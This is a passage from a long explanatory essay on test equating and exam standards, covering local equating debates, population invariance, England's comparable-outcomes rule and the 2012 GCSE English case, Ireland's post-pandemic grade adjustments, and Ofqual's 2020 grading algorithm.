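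The reasoning is that 68 was slightly unlucky for the first student and very lucky for the second. But nobody knows either student's true score, which is what the test is meant to estimate. If the score on X is the only evidence of ability, both students get the same estimate, and local equating reduces to a single conversion. To treat them differently, the programme needs more evidence, such as their scores on the anchor questions.

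van der Linden and Wiberg, in *Local observed-score equating with anchor-test designs*, used anchor scores in this way and found substantial bias in two traditional methods by comparison. Wiberg and van der Linden, in *Local linear observed-score equating*, tested a linear version. It had the least bias of the methods they compared, even when the two forms differed considerably in difficulty and when the length of the anchor varied. They measured bias as the distance from an equating that satisfies Lord's definition of equity. Since local equating aims at precisely that target, its success is good evidence that the method works as intended. It can't tell a sceptic whether the target is the right one.

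The *Journal of Educational Measurement* published a debate on that question in 2013. In *Some Conceptual Issues in Observed‐Score Equating*, van der Linden proposed deriving the correct conversion from equity alone and dropping several of the usual requirements. Neil Dorans replied in *On Attempting to Do What Lord Said Was Impossible* that these requirements are useful in practice and, unlike a student's ability, can be tested. He also doubted whether a programme could defend using an anchor score as a stand-in for ability. It would have to tell a student that her 68 became a 59, while her neighbour's 68 became a 69, because she had done worse on a handful of other questions.

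Paul Holland objected more harshly in *Comments on van der Linden's Critique and Proposal for Equating* that the proposal allows a different conversion for every test taker, "which is way past what equating actually does or hopes to achieve". He also complained that van der Linden required symmetry of the ideal conversion but not of the estimate a programme would use. A third commentary, *Statistical Models and Inference for the True Equating Transformation*, was more sympathetic. It called remarkable the idea of treating the correct conversion as an unknown quantity to estimate, with errors that researchers can study using the usual statistical methods. Van der Linden defended the need for several conversions in *More issues in observed-score equating*.

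Van der Linden wants equating to correct for measurement error at each ability level, while his critics want it to correct only for differences in difficulty between forms, and to score everyone who takes the same form by the same rule. Moses, who sets out both positions, adds that ability-specific scores would not support comparisons between people of different ability, which are a large part of what scores are for. He recommends keeping a single conversion and insisting on highly reliable forms, which reduces the differences between the ability-specific conversions. Programmes can still calculate those conversions to check how inequitable the single one is. This seems the better course for an exam that decides university places, where candidates must be able to see that the same answers earn the same score. It still leaves some inequity, which a programme with unreliable forms cannot remove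 by choosing a better formula.

### When the conversion depends on the group

Another problem with a single conversion is that someone has to choose the population used to estimate it. Equating also requires *population invariance*, which means that this choice does not change the conversion.

Measurement error can also break this requirement. Suppose the programme in the worked example had estimated its conversion from a stronger population, whose true scores averaged 60 instead of 50 with the same spread. The conversion would have been 60 + 0.79 × (x − 60). A score of 70 on X would have become 67.9 rather than 65.8, although the student and both forms were the same. Moses reports that some of the most serious problems in equating arise when a programme estimates a conversion from one group, such as volunteers in a special study, and applies it to another. A student's result then depends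 partly on other people's performance, as it did in England's 2020 grades.

Researchers can measure how far a conversion varies between groups. Dorans and Holland proposed the *root-mean-square difference* (RMSD), and von Davier and Liu (2006), in *Population Invariance of Test Equating and Linking*, collected studies that applied it to five testing programmes. At a given score x, it is:

RMSD(x) = √{ Σ w_g × [e_g(x) − e(x)]² } / SD(Y)

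Here e(x) is the conversion estimated from everyone, e_g(x) is the conversion estimated from group g alone, and w_g is that group's weight, usually its share of the population. Dividing by the standard deviation of Y lets researchers compare tests with different scales. A value of zero means that every group gets the same conversion at that score. To get one figure for the whole test, researchers average the squared differences over all the scores on X before taking the square root.

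Dorans and Holland showed that the formula becomes much simpler when each group's conversion is a straight line with the same slope. The RMSD then depends on how far each group's average lies from the overall average on each test, in standard deviations. Suppose that men and women are equally numerous, and that men average 0.2 standard deviations above the overall mean on X but only 0.05 above it on Y, with women below the mean by the same amounts. The RMSD is 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15 at every score. It would be zero, and invariance would hold, if the gap between men and women were the same on both tests, however large that gap was.

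If Y has a standard deviation of 10, an RMSD of 0.15 corresponds to 1.5 points. Psychometricians often treat half a point as the smallest difference that matters, because smaller ones usually disappear when the programme rounds scores to whole numbers. By that standard, this link clearly fails. The RMSD also understates the disagreement between men's and women's conversions, which are three points apart, because it compares each group with the whole population. Moses cites a warning from the psychometricians Michael Kolen and Robert Brennan that the RMSD can hide such differences between groups.

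The weights can also hide a bad result for a small group. Suppose a minority makes up 5% of test takers, and its conversion differs from the overall one by 3.8 points, while the majority's differs by 0.2 points. The RMSD is only 0.09 with weights based on population share, but 0.27 with equal weights. Von Davier and Liu's collection refers to arguments for equal weights, which make a bad result for a small group harder to mask.

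### The Advanced Placement exams

The Advanced Placement exams, which American school students take to earn university credit, combine multiple-choice questions with written answers. Dorans (2003) explains in *Population Invariance of Score Linking* that only the multiple-choice questions can serve as an anchor, because the programme publishes the written questions immediately after the exam and can't use them again. The anchor is therefore not a miniature version of the whole test, which makes these exams a good place to look for failures of invariance.

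Dorans, Holland and colleagues compared score links for men and women in *Invariance of Score Linking Across Gender Groups for Three Advanced Placement Program Examinations* (2003). A later study in von Davier and Liu's collection made the same comparison for Calculus AB, a first course in calculus, once with the multiple-choice questions alone and once with the written answers included. The risk that links will differ between groups probably depends on the subject. Multiple-choice and written calculus questions may draw on similar skills, while writing a history essay takes abilities that multiple-choice questions barely test. If women do better on the essays than expected from their multiple-choice results, women and men with the same anchor score will have different totals on average. A conversion estimated mostly from one sex's scores will then be wrong for the other.

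A programme that finds such a difference can hardly give men and women separate conversions, because the same answers would earn different scores depending on the candidate's sex. It can change the test or the anchor, or stop claiming that the scores are fully interchangeable. It also has to decide which groups to compare, since it will miss differences between groups it doesn't compare. One study in von Davier and Liu's collection divided people who took the American law school admission test by region, by whether they later applied to law school, and by whether a school admitted them.

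Even a perfect result on this check would not establish equity. If men and women in the worked example had the same distribution of true scores, both would have the same conversion and the RMSD would be zero. But a student of either sex with a true score of 70 would still have a 39% chance of reaching 68 through X and a 66% chance through Y.

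## Which standard to hold constant between cohorts

Because of the cost and the need for secrecy, England's exam boards do not try out new questions on students before an exam. They set the *grade boundaries*, the lowest mark that earns each grade, after students have sat the exam. Ministers and regulators expect the boards to maintain standards when they set these boundaries. "Maintain standards" could mean any of several objectives, and a board that achieves one can miss the others.

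Baird (2007), in *Alternative conceptions of comparability*, compares exam standards to those in the high jump, which can rise because officials raise the bar or because more people clear it. In 2003 critics of England's rising A-level pass rate said the exams were getting easier, while critics of a falling pass rate in Scotland's Higher English said the schools were failing. People can read both a rise and a fall as decline, so pass rates alone can't show whether a standard has held.

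### Three rules and one improved cohort

The simplest rule keeps the share of students who get each grade the same every year. Researchers call this *cohort referencing*. Baird notes that one researcher, Mike Cresswell, named it the "no-nonsense definition".

Another rule holds performance constant, so that work of the same quality earns the same grade however many students produce it. The grade boundary still moves with the difficulty of the exam, as it does in equating.

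Ofqual chose a third rule, *comparable outcomes*. In *LB Lewisham & Ors v AQA, Edexcel, Ofqual & Ors*, the judge Elias (2013) quotes its principle for new qualifications, which is that students should get the grade they would have got in the old version. Similar cohorts should therefore get similar results. For GCSEs, which students take at 16, the exam boards compare the new cohort with an earlier one on national tests that both took at 11. They use this comparison to predict the new cohort's grades, then find the boundary that would produce them.

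Suppose 1,000 students sat an exam last year. Their marks were normally distributed, with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and the 159 students who scored 70 or more got an A. This year another 1,000 students average 65 on an equally hard paper. Two of the five extra marks come from a stronger intake, as shown by tests taken at age 11, and three come from better teaching since then.

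| Rule | Mark needed for an A | Students with an A |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | 75 | 159 |
| Same performance | 70 | 309 |
| Comparable outcomes | 73 | 212 |

Fixed grade shares give this year's students no credit for the stronger intake or the better teaching. Holding performance constant gives credit for both and nearly doubles the number of As. Comparable outcomes gives credit for the stronger intake but, like equating with covariates, gives none for the better teaching, because students took the tests at 11 before they received it.

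The 97 students who scored at least 70 but less than 73 lose most from comparable outcomes, because their work would have earned an A last year and now earns a B. Last year's students benefit if they are competing for the same university places, since fewer of this year's applicants outrank them. If performance is held constant instead, the 97 get their As, but a student who scored 69 last year loses out because she might have scored 72 with this year's teaching.

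The result is harsher if only some schools improve. Suppose better teaching adds six marks in half the schools and nothing in the other half. The average is still 65, and comparable outcomes still allows 212 As, with the boundary at about 73.4. In the schools where teaching has not changed, 64 of the 500 students get an A, compared with 106 if no school had improved. Their work is the same in both cases, but they lose 42 As because teaching improved at other schools.

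Elias says comparable outcomes works when the cohorts are similar in ability, the earlier standard was appropriate, and teaching and learning have not changed substantially across the country. He thought a large core subject such as English would meet these conditions in practice. The invented cohort does not meet the last one. Ofqual's rule works much better when a qualification is new and its first students do worse because the course is unfamiliar. Holding the required performance constant would penalize those students for being first, which comparable outcomes avoids.

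### What a shared grade should mean

Cresswell also proposed a broader definition, which researchers call "catch-all". Under this definition, two exams have the same standard if they would give the same spread of grades to two groups of students alike in ability, prior attainment, motivation and the quality of their teaching. The improved cohort therefore deserves more As than comparable outcomes allows, since its teaching was better. To apply the definition, a board would have to measure the quality of teaching, which it cannot infer from prior attainment.

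Paul Newton, another assessment researcher, later classified definitions of comparability by what students with the same grade should have in common. This could be the knowledge and skill they showed, the causes of their attainment, such as ability and effort, or their chances of success in later study. He also objected that researchers often confuse a definition of comparability with a method for checking it. Predicting grades from tests at 11 is a method, and it does not determine what the grades should mean. If a university is interested in later success, whether 70 or 73 should earn an A depends on whether the benefits of better teaching last into a degree course.

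Baird, Cresswell and Newton (2000), in *Would the real gold standard please step forward?*, concluded that England should not settle on one definition of an examination standard. People disagree about what a standard is, so nobody can maintain one to everyone's satisfaction. The researchers argued that exam boards should expect challenges from conflicting points of view and be open about how they set standards and how problematic the idea of a standard is.

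The disagreement extends beyond comparisons over time. *Editorial introduction* (Newton, Baird and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes these from comparisons between exam boards and between subjects. A paper published by the SQA, then Scotland's exam body, describes a statistical finding that GCSE Chinese was too hard. The board would have had to lower the grade boundaries dramatically to bring it into line with other languages. The subject's examiners were horrified and said that what remained would not be a GCSE in Chinese.

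Baird ties the choice of definition to how people use grades. Fixed shares might work well if employers and universities compared only students who took the same subject in the same year, and knew the syllabuses. In England they compare applicants from different years, and in 2007 there were 251 A-level and 301 GCSE syllabuses. Fixed shares would also give an easy syllabus the same results as a hard one. Like rescaling every sitting to the same average, they would reward students for choosing subjects that attract weak candidates and hide any improvement in schools.

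The choice therefore depends on values, but it isn't arbitrary. A government that wants to know whether schools are improving has good reason to hold the performance standard constant. A university with a fixed number of places mainly needs grades that rank its applicants fairly. The choice is difficult because the same grades have to serve both purposes.

### The GCSE English dispute of 2012

In summer 2012, England's exam boards awarded new GCSE English qualifications for the first time. Students could complete units in January or June, and the boards published the grade boundaries after each sitting. Many teachers assumed that the January boundaries would still apply in June.

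On the lower-tier GCSE English written paper from AQA, the largest board, the mark needed for a C rose from 43 to 53 out of 80. At another board, Edexcel, the boundary for a unit of supervised classroom work rose from 55 to 65 out of 96, although the tasks were identical. A C in English can decide whether a student may go on to further education or an apprenticeship. SecEd's *GCSE English verdict* describes a boy who got two A*s, four As and a D in English, and had to redo the course while taking four A levels.

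The boards had much better evidence in June than in January. Only 766 students submitted Edexcel's unit in January, compared with 24,095 in June, and predictions based on tests taken at age 11 are unreliable for a small and possibly untypical group. The June figures suggested that January's boundaries had been too generous. If AQA had kept January's boundary for its speaking and listening unit, more than 86% of students would have reached a C in it, compared with 67% in English as a whole. Ofqual also found strong evidence that some teachers had marked leniently in June to lift students over the expected boundary.

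Ofqual required the boards to report and justify any result that differed from the prediction by more than 1%. Edexcel's senior examiners at first recommended keeping January's boundaries for the two units in dispute. The officer responsible for Edexcel's grades later proposed 62 for the classroom unit, but Ofqual refused because Edexcel had not shown that standards had risen. Ofqual and Edexcel settled on 65. Edexcel's head of technical support suggested that performance might have improved because the new course had more classroom assessment and let students resit units. More students could then meet the published description of a C without being any cleverer. In this real cohort, holding performance constant would give different grades from holding outcomes constant, and Ofqual had already said that outcomes came first.

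More than 150 councils, schools, teachers and pupils took AQA, Edexcel and Ofqual to the High Court to make the boards regrade the June work using January's boundaries. Elias and a second judge dismissed the claims in February 2013.

Elias accepted much of the complaint, agreeing that the boards had treated January's students more generously and that candidates for the same qualification are entitled to the same standard. The boards' reply that they had followed the same procedure both times was not enough. They and Ofqual needed a justification, which he found in the effect on other cohorts. Extending January's leniency would have favoured the students of 2012 over those of earlier years. Some students who took units in June 2012 would not finish until 2013, so the same grievance would have reappeared a year later with "different victims". Because few students had taken the units in January,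 a correction in June also limited the number who kept an undeserved advantage.

The claimants had asked the court to put fairness within a year ahead of fairness between years. Elias answered that there was "no obvious or right answer" about where the unfairness should fall, and that Ofqual was entitled to choose as it did. The judgment therefore shows that comparable outcomes was a lawful objective, but not that it was the best one, and Ofqual could have allowed looser boundaries.

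Elias and the regulator, Ofqual, both blamed the structure of the qualification. Ofqual wrote in *A week is a long time in education* (2013) that any solution would have been unfair to someone. Experts had predicted the problem. The boards published grade boundaries halfway through a course, which encouraged students to expect consistency within the year, but Ofqual's policy required consistency between years. Students found out which would take priority only when they got their results.

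### Ireland's gradual return

Ireland faced a similar conflict after the pandemic. Its final school exam, the Leaving Certificate, largely determines who gets which college place. Overall results rose by 4.4 percentage points in 2020, when teachers' estimates replaced the exams, and by another 2.6 points in 2021, when students could use both exams and teacher-based grades (Government of Ireland, *Minister Foley announces phased return to normal Leaving Certificate outcomes*, 2024).

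When all students sat exams again in 2022, Ireland's State Examinations Commission marked them as usual and then added marks to keep overall results at the 2021 level. The government wanted to avoid what it called a "cliff-edge", in which new applicants would compete for places against people with inflated grades from earlier years. According to the Oireachtas' *Education Standards* (2025), a record of a minister's answer to the Irish parliament, about 13% of new students in higher education typically finished school the year before.

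In April 2024 the education minister announced that the extra marks would start to shrink in 2025. Casey (2026), in *Covid still in play*, and the Irish Examiner's *Third of this year’s Leaving Certificate grades bumped up* (2026) give the results so far:

| Year | Average addition (percentage points) | Grades raised by the addition | Top grades at higher level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | none | none | 5.9% |
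| 2024 | about 7 | 68% | about 15% |
| 2025 | 5.8 | 52.4% | 12.1% |
| 2026 | 4 | 35.5% | 10.1% |

Weaker results receive more. In 2026 the addition ranged from 7 points at the bottom of the scale to 2.3 at the top.

Each cohort since 2025 has been at a slight disadvantage to the one before. The Irish Times (2026) reports that students receive about one fewer raised grade each with every passing year, and that 20,527 of the applicants for college places in 2026 had sat the exam in an earlier year. If Ireland had removed the whole addition at once, a single cohort would have borne the entire loss. But under the gradual method, the same script could earn a higher grade in 2024 than in 2026, and colleges have increasingly had to use lotteries for popular courses, so some students with very high marks miss their first choice.

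The Government of Ireland's *Minister McEntee confirms assessment adjustments for Leaving Certificate 2026* records that in late 2025 the government still hoped it might need no addition in 2027. By August 2026 the Commission had confirmed one final addition in 2027.

Ireland's objective was to keep the gap between neighbouring cohorts small, because those cohorts compete with each other. This suits the main use of the grades, though it is neither constant performance nor comparable outcomes in Ofqual's sense. Students in 2025 also knew more than a year ahead that their results would be lower. Students in England found out what the objective meant for them on results day, both in 2012 and in 2020, after the minister's direction to preserve the usual profile of grades.

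### Fairness between groups

The claimants in the English case also argued that Ofqual should have checked whether June's boundaries most disadvantaged students whose first language was not English, who might have been more likely to take their units late. Elias rejected this argument because nobody thought the boundaries should differ between groups. He took fairness to mean applying the same rule to everyone, while the claimants were also asking about each group's results.

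Cheng (2026), in *Fairness Issues and Evaluation in Psychometrics and AI/ML*, compares definitions of fairness in testing with those in machine learning, where researchers build models that learn to make predictions from data. Many of the machine-learning definitions turn out to have close relatives in debates about hiring tests in the 1970s. Three of them compare groups:

- *Independence* requires that the same share of each group be successful, for instance in gaining admission to a course.
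- *Separation* requires that people who would pass the course have the same chance of admission whatever their group, and likewise for people who would fail it.
- *Sufficiency* requires that, among the people admitted, the same share of each group go on to pass.

All three sound reasonable, but they generally can't all hold at once when the groups have different *base rates*, meaning different shares of people who would pass. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a course, and 60 in group A and 30 in group B would pass it. In both groups, an entrance test admits 80% of those who would pass and 20% of those who would fail.

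| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted, would pass | 48 | 24 |
| Admitted, would fail | 8 | 14 |
| Share of applicants admitted | 56% | 38% |
| Share of those admitted who would pass | 86% | 63% |

Separation holds by construction. Independence fails, because the test admits 56% of one group and 38% of the other. Under a rule of thumb in American employment guidelines, every group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's, but here the lower rate is only 68% of the higher. Sufficiency also fails, because an admitted applicant from group B is much more likely to fail the course. A larger share of that group's applicants were unqualified, so a larger share of those admitted got in by mistake.

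Different numbers would not solve the problem. Let p be the share of a group who would pass, t the share of those people whom the test admits, and f the share of the others whom it admits. Then:

share admitted = tp + f(1 − p)

share of those admitted who would pass = tp / [tp + f(1 − p)]

Separation means that t and f are the same for both groups. If p differs, the shares admitted can be equal only if t = f, which makes the test no better than a lottery. Leaving aside a test that admits nobody who would pass, the pass rates among those admitted can be equal only if f = 0, meaning that the test admits nobody who would fail. Even a perfect test would admit 60 people from group A and 30 from group B. The college could satisfy independence and sufficiency by admitting 30 people from each group, all of whom would pass. It would then turn away half of the capable applicants in group A and none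 in group B.

Cheng concludes that an institution has to choose a criterion, or balance several, according to the context and the law. None of the criteria is a good objective on its own. A college could satisfy independence, for example, by drawing 40 names from each group at random.

*Individual fairness* instead requires similar people to receive similar treatment. This avoids comparing group totals, but someone has to define "similar", and the dispute over GCSE English shows how much depends on the definition. If two students are similar when they produce equally good work, January's and June's candidates deserved the same boundary. Comparable outcomes treats students alike if "similar" means having the same attainment at 11, even though their work differs. Lord's equity requirement uses a third definition and compares people with the same true score.

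*Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (Suk, 2026), a published commentary on Cheng's article, argues that most of these criteria concern equality and neglect equity. Equity in Suk's sense, which differs from Lord's, may require treating people differently to reduce unjust gaps in their results. A test that adapts to each person's language or interests treats people differently, but it won't necessarily narrow those gaps unless someone designs it to. Suk acknowledges that aiming for smaller gaps is itself a value judgment.

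Suk also argues that statistical comparisons can reveal a gap between groups, but that explaining it requires a causal model, however much data researchers collect. In one such model, group membership can affect a person's answer to a test question through ability, which counts as legitimate, or directly, which counts as unfair. Researchers have to decide which routes are legitimate before they can measure the unfair ones.

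The same decision arises with the improved cohort. Under comparable outcomes, a student can earn a higher grade because her school teaches better than others that year, but not because teaching has improved by the same amount everywhere. Someone who thinks good teaching is a legitimate reason for a higher grade needs a reason to treat the two cases differently. The best available reason is practical: a regulator can see that one school's students outperform another's on the same paper, but without a stable test it cannot easily distinguish a national improvement from an easier exam.

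## What the 2020 grades did to students and where the fault lay

The national results that Ofqual issued on 13 August 2020 were close to what Williamson had asked for. *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, Ofqual's interim report, allows a comparison with the 2019 exams and with the centre assessment grades, the grades that schools judged their students most likely to have achieved:

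| A-level grade | 2019 exams | Teachers' grades, 2020 | Ofqual's grades, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 7.7% | 13.9% | 8.9% |
| A or above | 25.2% | 37.7% | 27.6% |
| B or above | 51.1% | 64.9% | 53.8% |
| C or above | 75.5% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| E or above (a pass) | 97.5% | 99.7% | 98.2% |

Teachers' grades would have raised the share of grades at A or above by 12.5 percentage points, after a change of one point the year before. The model limited the rise to 2.4 points. Universities base their offers on combinations of grades, and these hardly changed. Among students taking three A-levels, 3.5% got three As, compared with 3.6% in 2019.

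The teachers had not necessarily been careless or dishonest. Nearly all those whom Ofqual interviewed said they had graded students on what they should be able to achieve, without allowing for the few each year who have a bad day. Even accurate predictions for individuals can add up to national results that no exam would produce. In Taylor's example from the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children’s services* (2020), 1,000 students each have an 80% chance of an A. An A is the most likely grade for each student, so a teacher who answers Ofqual's question correctly 1,000 times awards about 200 more As than an exam would.

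### The lowered grades

Ofqual lowered 39.1% of the teachers' A-level grades, about 281,000 out of 718,276. It lowered 35.6% by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three or more, and it raised 2.2%. Teachers had expected about 2,000 fails, and Ofqual's model produced about 13,000.

Ofqual emphasized that 96.4% of its grades were within one grade of the teachers'. But one grade can decide a university place, since a student who gets ABB has missed an offer of AAB.

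Teachers were optimistic, so a lowered grade wasn't always wrong. Nobody can check the 2020 grades against exams that never took place, so the best evidence comes from Ofqual's tests, in which it used the model to predict the 2019 results. The prediction matched the real grade exactly for 67.9% of students in history, 65.0% in biology, 60.6% in maths, 49.7% in French and 26.7% in Italian. The average across all 55 subjects, weighted by the number of students, was about 61%, so roughly four in ten predicted grades were wrong.

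The tests also overstated the model's accuracy. The model needed a ranking of the students in each school, and teachers had not ranked anyone in 2019, so Ofqual used the order of students' actual exam marks. In 2020 the rankings came from teachers, who had to guess the order. Suppose a class of ten would get five As and five Bs, and the model predicts those totals correctly. With the real order, all ten grades are right. If a teacher swaps the fifth- and sixth-best students, two of the ten are wrong.

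In small classes, Ofqual gave the teachers' grades some or all of the weight in 2020. Leaving this rule out of the tests had the opposite effect. The figure for Italian is therefore a poor guide to 2020, when 86% of the schools entering students for Italian had groups small enough to keep their teachers' grades.

Ofqual argued that the model was about as accurate as ordinary marking, which is also imperfect. Huy Duong, a parent who had warned of the model's flaws before results day, disputed this in *How bad were Ofqual's grades*. He cited Ofqual's own research on how often an exam grade in 2018 matched the one a senior examiner would have given. The model did about as well as marking in English language, where the figure was 61%, but not in economics, where it was 74%, or maths, where it was 96%. The comparison is also generous to the model, because marking research measures how examiners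 differ over a student's own work, and in 2020 students had no exam work to mark.

The error rate also depended on class size. Duong calculated from Ofqual's figures that nearly 35% of biology grades would be wrong in a class of 49, and about 45% in a class of 24.

### The best student in a class of twenty

These averages hide a problem that had little to do with chance. Suppose nobody at a school got an A* in chemistry in the past three years. The school had 60 chemistry students over those years and has 20 this year, which is too many for the small-class rule to apply.

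The model predicted what share of each class would get each grade, then gave out the grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. It calculated the shares with the formula P = c + r(q − p). Here P is the share of a class that gets a certain grade or better, c is the school's recent share, q and p are the shares predicted from the GCSE results of this year's and earlier students, and r reflects how many have such results on record. Suppose that for an A*, c = 0, q = 3%, p = 2% and r = 1. Then:

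P = 0 + 1 × (3% − 2%) = 1%

In a class of 20, Ofqual's calculation put the top-ranked student at the midpoint of her place in the ranking, which is (1 − 0.5)/20 = 2.5%. She would get a provisional A* only if the predicted share of A* grades for the class were at least 2.5%. The predicted share is 1%, so nobody in the class gets one. Even if her teachers thought she was the best chemist they had ever taught, they could do no more for her than rank her first.

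Her own GCSE results count slightly, because they are part of q. In an illustrative table in Ofqual's interim report, students in the top tenth at GCSE have a 36.1% chance of an A*, and those in the fifth tenth have 0.5%. If this year's class matches earlier ones except that one student from the top tenth replaces one from the fifth, q rises by (36.1% − 0.5%)/20, or 1.8 percentage points. That is still short of 2.5%, so the class would need a second student with similar GCSEs before the first could get an A*. In a class of 50, the top student's position is 1%, and the original P of 1% would have been just enough.

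A final national adjustment could still have given her an A*. Ofqual converted each student's position into a mark, with 100 marks to a grade, and then moved the grade boundaries to bring the national totals into line with their targets. If P for an A or above was 10% at her school, she had 583 marks, and the provisional boundary for an A* was 600. She would get an A* only if that boundary fell by at least 17 marks, which depended on other people's results.

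The same arithmetic also produced fails at the bottom of the ranking. In a worked example that Ofqual published, 4 of a school's 89 earlier students had failed, so the student ranked last of 35 in 2020 provisionally received a fail, whatever grade the teachers had given.

Ofqual had foreseen the problem of strong students at weak schools. David Johnston, an MP on the House of Commons Education Committee, said that Ofqual had thought it affected about 0.2% of young people, and asked why it had not asked schools to name them. Taylor replied that Ofqual had looked for schools whose grades were realistic for everyone except one student far ahead of the rest. He said that deciding such cases needed human judgment, and that Ofqual had been exploring ways to tell these students on results day that they probably had good grounds for appeal, though they would still have received the wrong grades first.

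### Small classes and private schools

If the chemist had been one of only three students, at a school that had entered nine in the previous three years, she would have kept her teachers' A*, because Ofqual relied wholly or partly on teachers' grades for small classes. Teachers were generally optimistic, so subjects with small classes did well. The share of grades at A or above rose by 0.8 percentage points in maths, but by 13.3 in German and 16.5 in music.

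The grades of students who took both maths and further maths show that this had little to do with ability. In 2019, 73.3% of them got a higher grade in maths, and only 0.2% got a higher grade in further maths, the harder subject. In 2020 the figures were 57.4% and 3.1%. Ofqual's interim report attributes the change to class size, as further maths classes are usually smaller.

Small classes are also more common in private schools, and the effect is visible in the share of grades at A or above:

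| Type of school | 2019 | 2020 | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

Ofqual could have offset the generous grades in small classes by lowering everyone else's further. It decided not to, because students in large classes would then have got lower grades than the statistics predicted. Those students still lost out relative to the private-school students, who were competing with them for the same university places.

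When the House of Commons Education Committee pressed Taylor on this, he replied that standardization had reduced the private schools' advantage. He was comparing Ofqual's grades with the teachers' grades, whereas the table compares them with the 2019 exam results, so both claims can be true. Taylor's comparison is the right one for choosing between the two sets of grades available that August. But Ofqual had set out to give students the grades they would have got in exams, and the 2019 results are a better guide to those. The gap between private schools and colleges grew from 23.4 points in 2019 to 27.8 points in Ofqual's grades.

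### The dispute over disadvantage

Robert Halfon, who chaired the committee, raised the gap between poorer and richer students. At grade C and above, Ofqual had reduced the teachers' figures by 10.42 percentage points for students from poorer backgrounds and by 8.34 for those from richer ones. This difference could arise without bias against poorer students, though it looks like bias. Suppose exams would have given a C or better to 70% of the poorer group and 85% of the richer one, and teachers predicted 80.42% and 93.34%. A model that gave both groups the results they would have got in exams would make exactly these reductions.

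These figures don't settle the matter, because a model that was too harsh on poorer students could also produce them. Michelle Meadows, Ofqual's research director, answered that students' lives depend on their final grades, not on the size of the adjustment. Ofqual had compared the final grades of social and ethnic groups with those of earlier years, and the changes were about as small as usual. Taylor added that strong candidates from disadvantaged communities did better, relative to others, under Ofqual's grades than under the teachers'.

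Ofqual's evidence is a reasonable defence against the charge that the model widened the gaps between social groups. It doesn't address the harm to the chemist, whose school's record limited her grade. If another disadvantaged student got a better grade than an exam would have given, the two errors cancel out in the group's average, so comparing averages can't reveal them, just as matching score distributions can hide errors in individual scores.

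### The appeals and the withdrawal

One of the two remedies Ofqual had counted on for students with wrong grades was an extra series of exams in the autumn. When the government cancelled the summer exams, people expected universities to hold places open until January for students who took the autumn ones. But schools stayed closed for longer than expected, and no arrangements were made for late entry. Taylor told the House of Commons Education Committee that by July the autumn exams were no longer a reasonable alternative.

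The other remedy was an appeal. Students who appeal can normally ask for their exam script to be marked again, but in 2020 there were no scripts, only predictions. Taylor could see no sensible way to hear an appeal from a student who simply thought she would have got a B instead of a C. He thought a central reason the process felt unfair was that students had no chance to do anything about their own grades.

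After Scotland abandoned its standardized grades, Williamson announced that students in England could appeal using their results in mock exams. Ofqual doubted that this could produce valid grades, because few students had sat a full set of mocks under exam conditions. Head teachers had also signed statements giving each student's most likely grade, and an appeal based on a few mock papers would mean asking them to sign a second statement contradicting the first.

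Ofqual decided to accept mock results as grounds for an appeal but to cap successful students' grades at the school's original grade. It published these rules at about three o'clock on Saturday 15 August. Taylor said Williamson's office had agreed. That evening Williamson called to say that the rules did not reflect government policy, and Ofqual's board met at about ten and took them down. The board expected that appeals based on mocks would eventually give 85% or 90% of candidates their teachers' grades, but after a delay that could make them lose university places. It also expected a minority to be left out because they had no suitable mock results. On Sunday the board decided to give everyone the teachers' grades, and the government announced the decision on Monday 17 August.

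Students whose grade the model had raised kept the higher one. Students whose schools had already held grades down to match past results were left without a remedy. One teacher told the MP David Simmonds that a school with three A* students could submit only one A* if it had got one the year before. Simmonds could find no such rule in the official guidance but said the complaint was common. After the withdrawal, these cautious grades became final, as did the higher grades from more generous schools. Duong noted that the students affected might have no right of appeal, since their schools had meant to submit those grades.

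### The cost to other cohorts

The withdrawal moved part of the unfairness to people outside the 2020 cohort. At least 37.7% of A-level grades were now A or above, half as many again as in 2019. Anyone who had left school in 2019 and applied to university a year later was competing against much higher grades. Taylor acknowledged that the episode had also disrupted universities and the students due to finish in 2021. By September, Simmonds was receiving many more complaints about the consequences of the withdrawal than about the original results.

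England used teachers' grades again in 2021, and the share of grades at A or above reached 44.3%. Exams returned in 2022, when Ofqual aimed for results about midway between those of 2019 and 2021, and the share fell to 35.9%. In 2023 Ofqual returned to roughly the 2019 standard, and the share fell to 26.5%. England took two years to reverse the rise in grades, a change that Ireland has spread over many years. The students of 2022 and 2023 had no part in the decisions of August 2020, yet many of them got lower grades than students of the same ability one or two years older.

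Dropping the usual grade distribution also hurt people. This shows that the distribution had a real purpose, but not that Ofqual should have kept its grades.

### Was the model badly built?

Several critics thought Ofqual had simply built a poor model and that the remedy was a better one. Duong objected that a school's past results are only weakly related to its current students' ability and may change sharply from year to year. At Matthew Arnold School in Oxford, for example, the share of A*s varied threefold between 2017 and 2019. He also cited Professor George Constantinides, who found that adjusting for students' GCSE results could produce anomalous grades.

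The Royal Statistical Society had offered to help with the model but complained that Ofqual's conditions made this impossible. Meadows replied that the external advisory group included a member of the society's education policy group. Halfon asked why Ofqual had not run a full rehearsal with the 2020 data in the two months between the schools' submissions and results day. Taylor said Ofqual had been examining anomalies throughout June. Its lawyers had advised that extra rules to correct them would involve arbitrary judgments that Ofqual couldn't justify.

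Better outside scrutiny might well have improved the treatment of small classes and outlying students. But Ofqual's tests suggest that a different statistical model would not have made the grades much more accurate. It compared 11 approaches, although it did not fully test all of them in every subject. These are the results for four A-levels:

| Subject | Exact matches, chosen model | Exact matches, most accurate model |
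|---|---|---|
| Biology | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| French | 50.0% | 52.2% |
| Drama | 52.9% | 54.0% |
| Religious studies | 56.7% | 58.4% |

The best alternative model would have corrected about two in every hundred French grades and fewer in the other subjects. Most of the errors were common to all the models, which used much the same information about schools' past results and students' earlier attainment.

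A method that gave teachers' grades more influence over each school's results might have done better, especially for the chemist. Ofqual could not test one properly because it had no comparable set of teachers' grades from 2019. It also argued that such a method would reward the schools that had graded most generously.

### Could any method have worked without exams?

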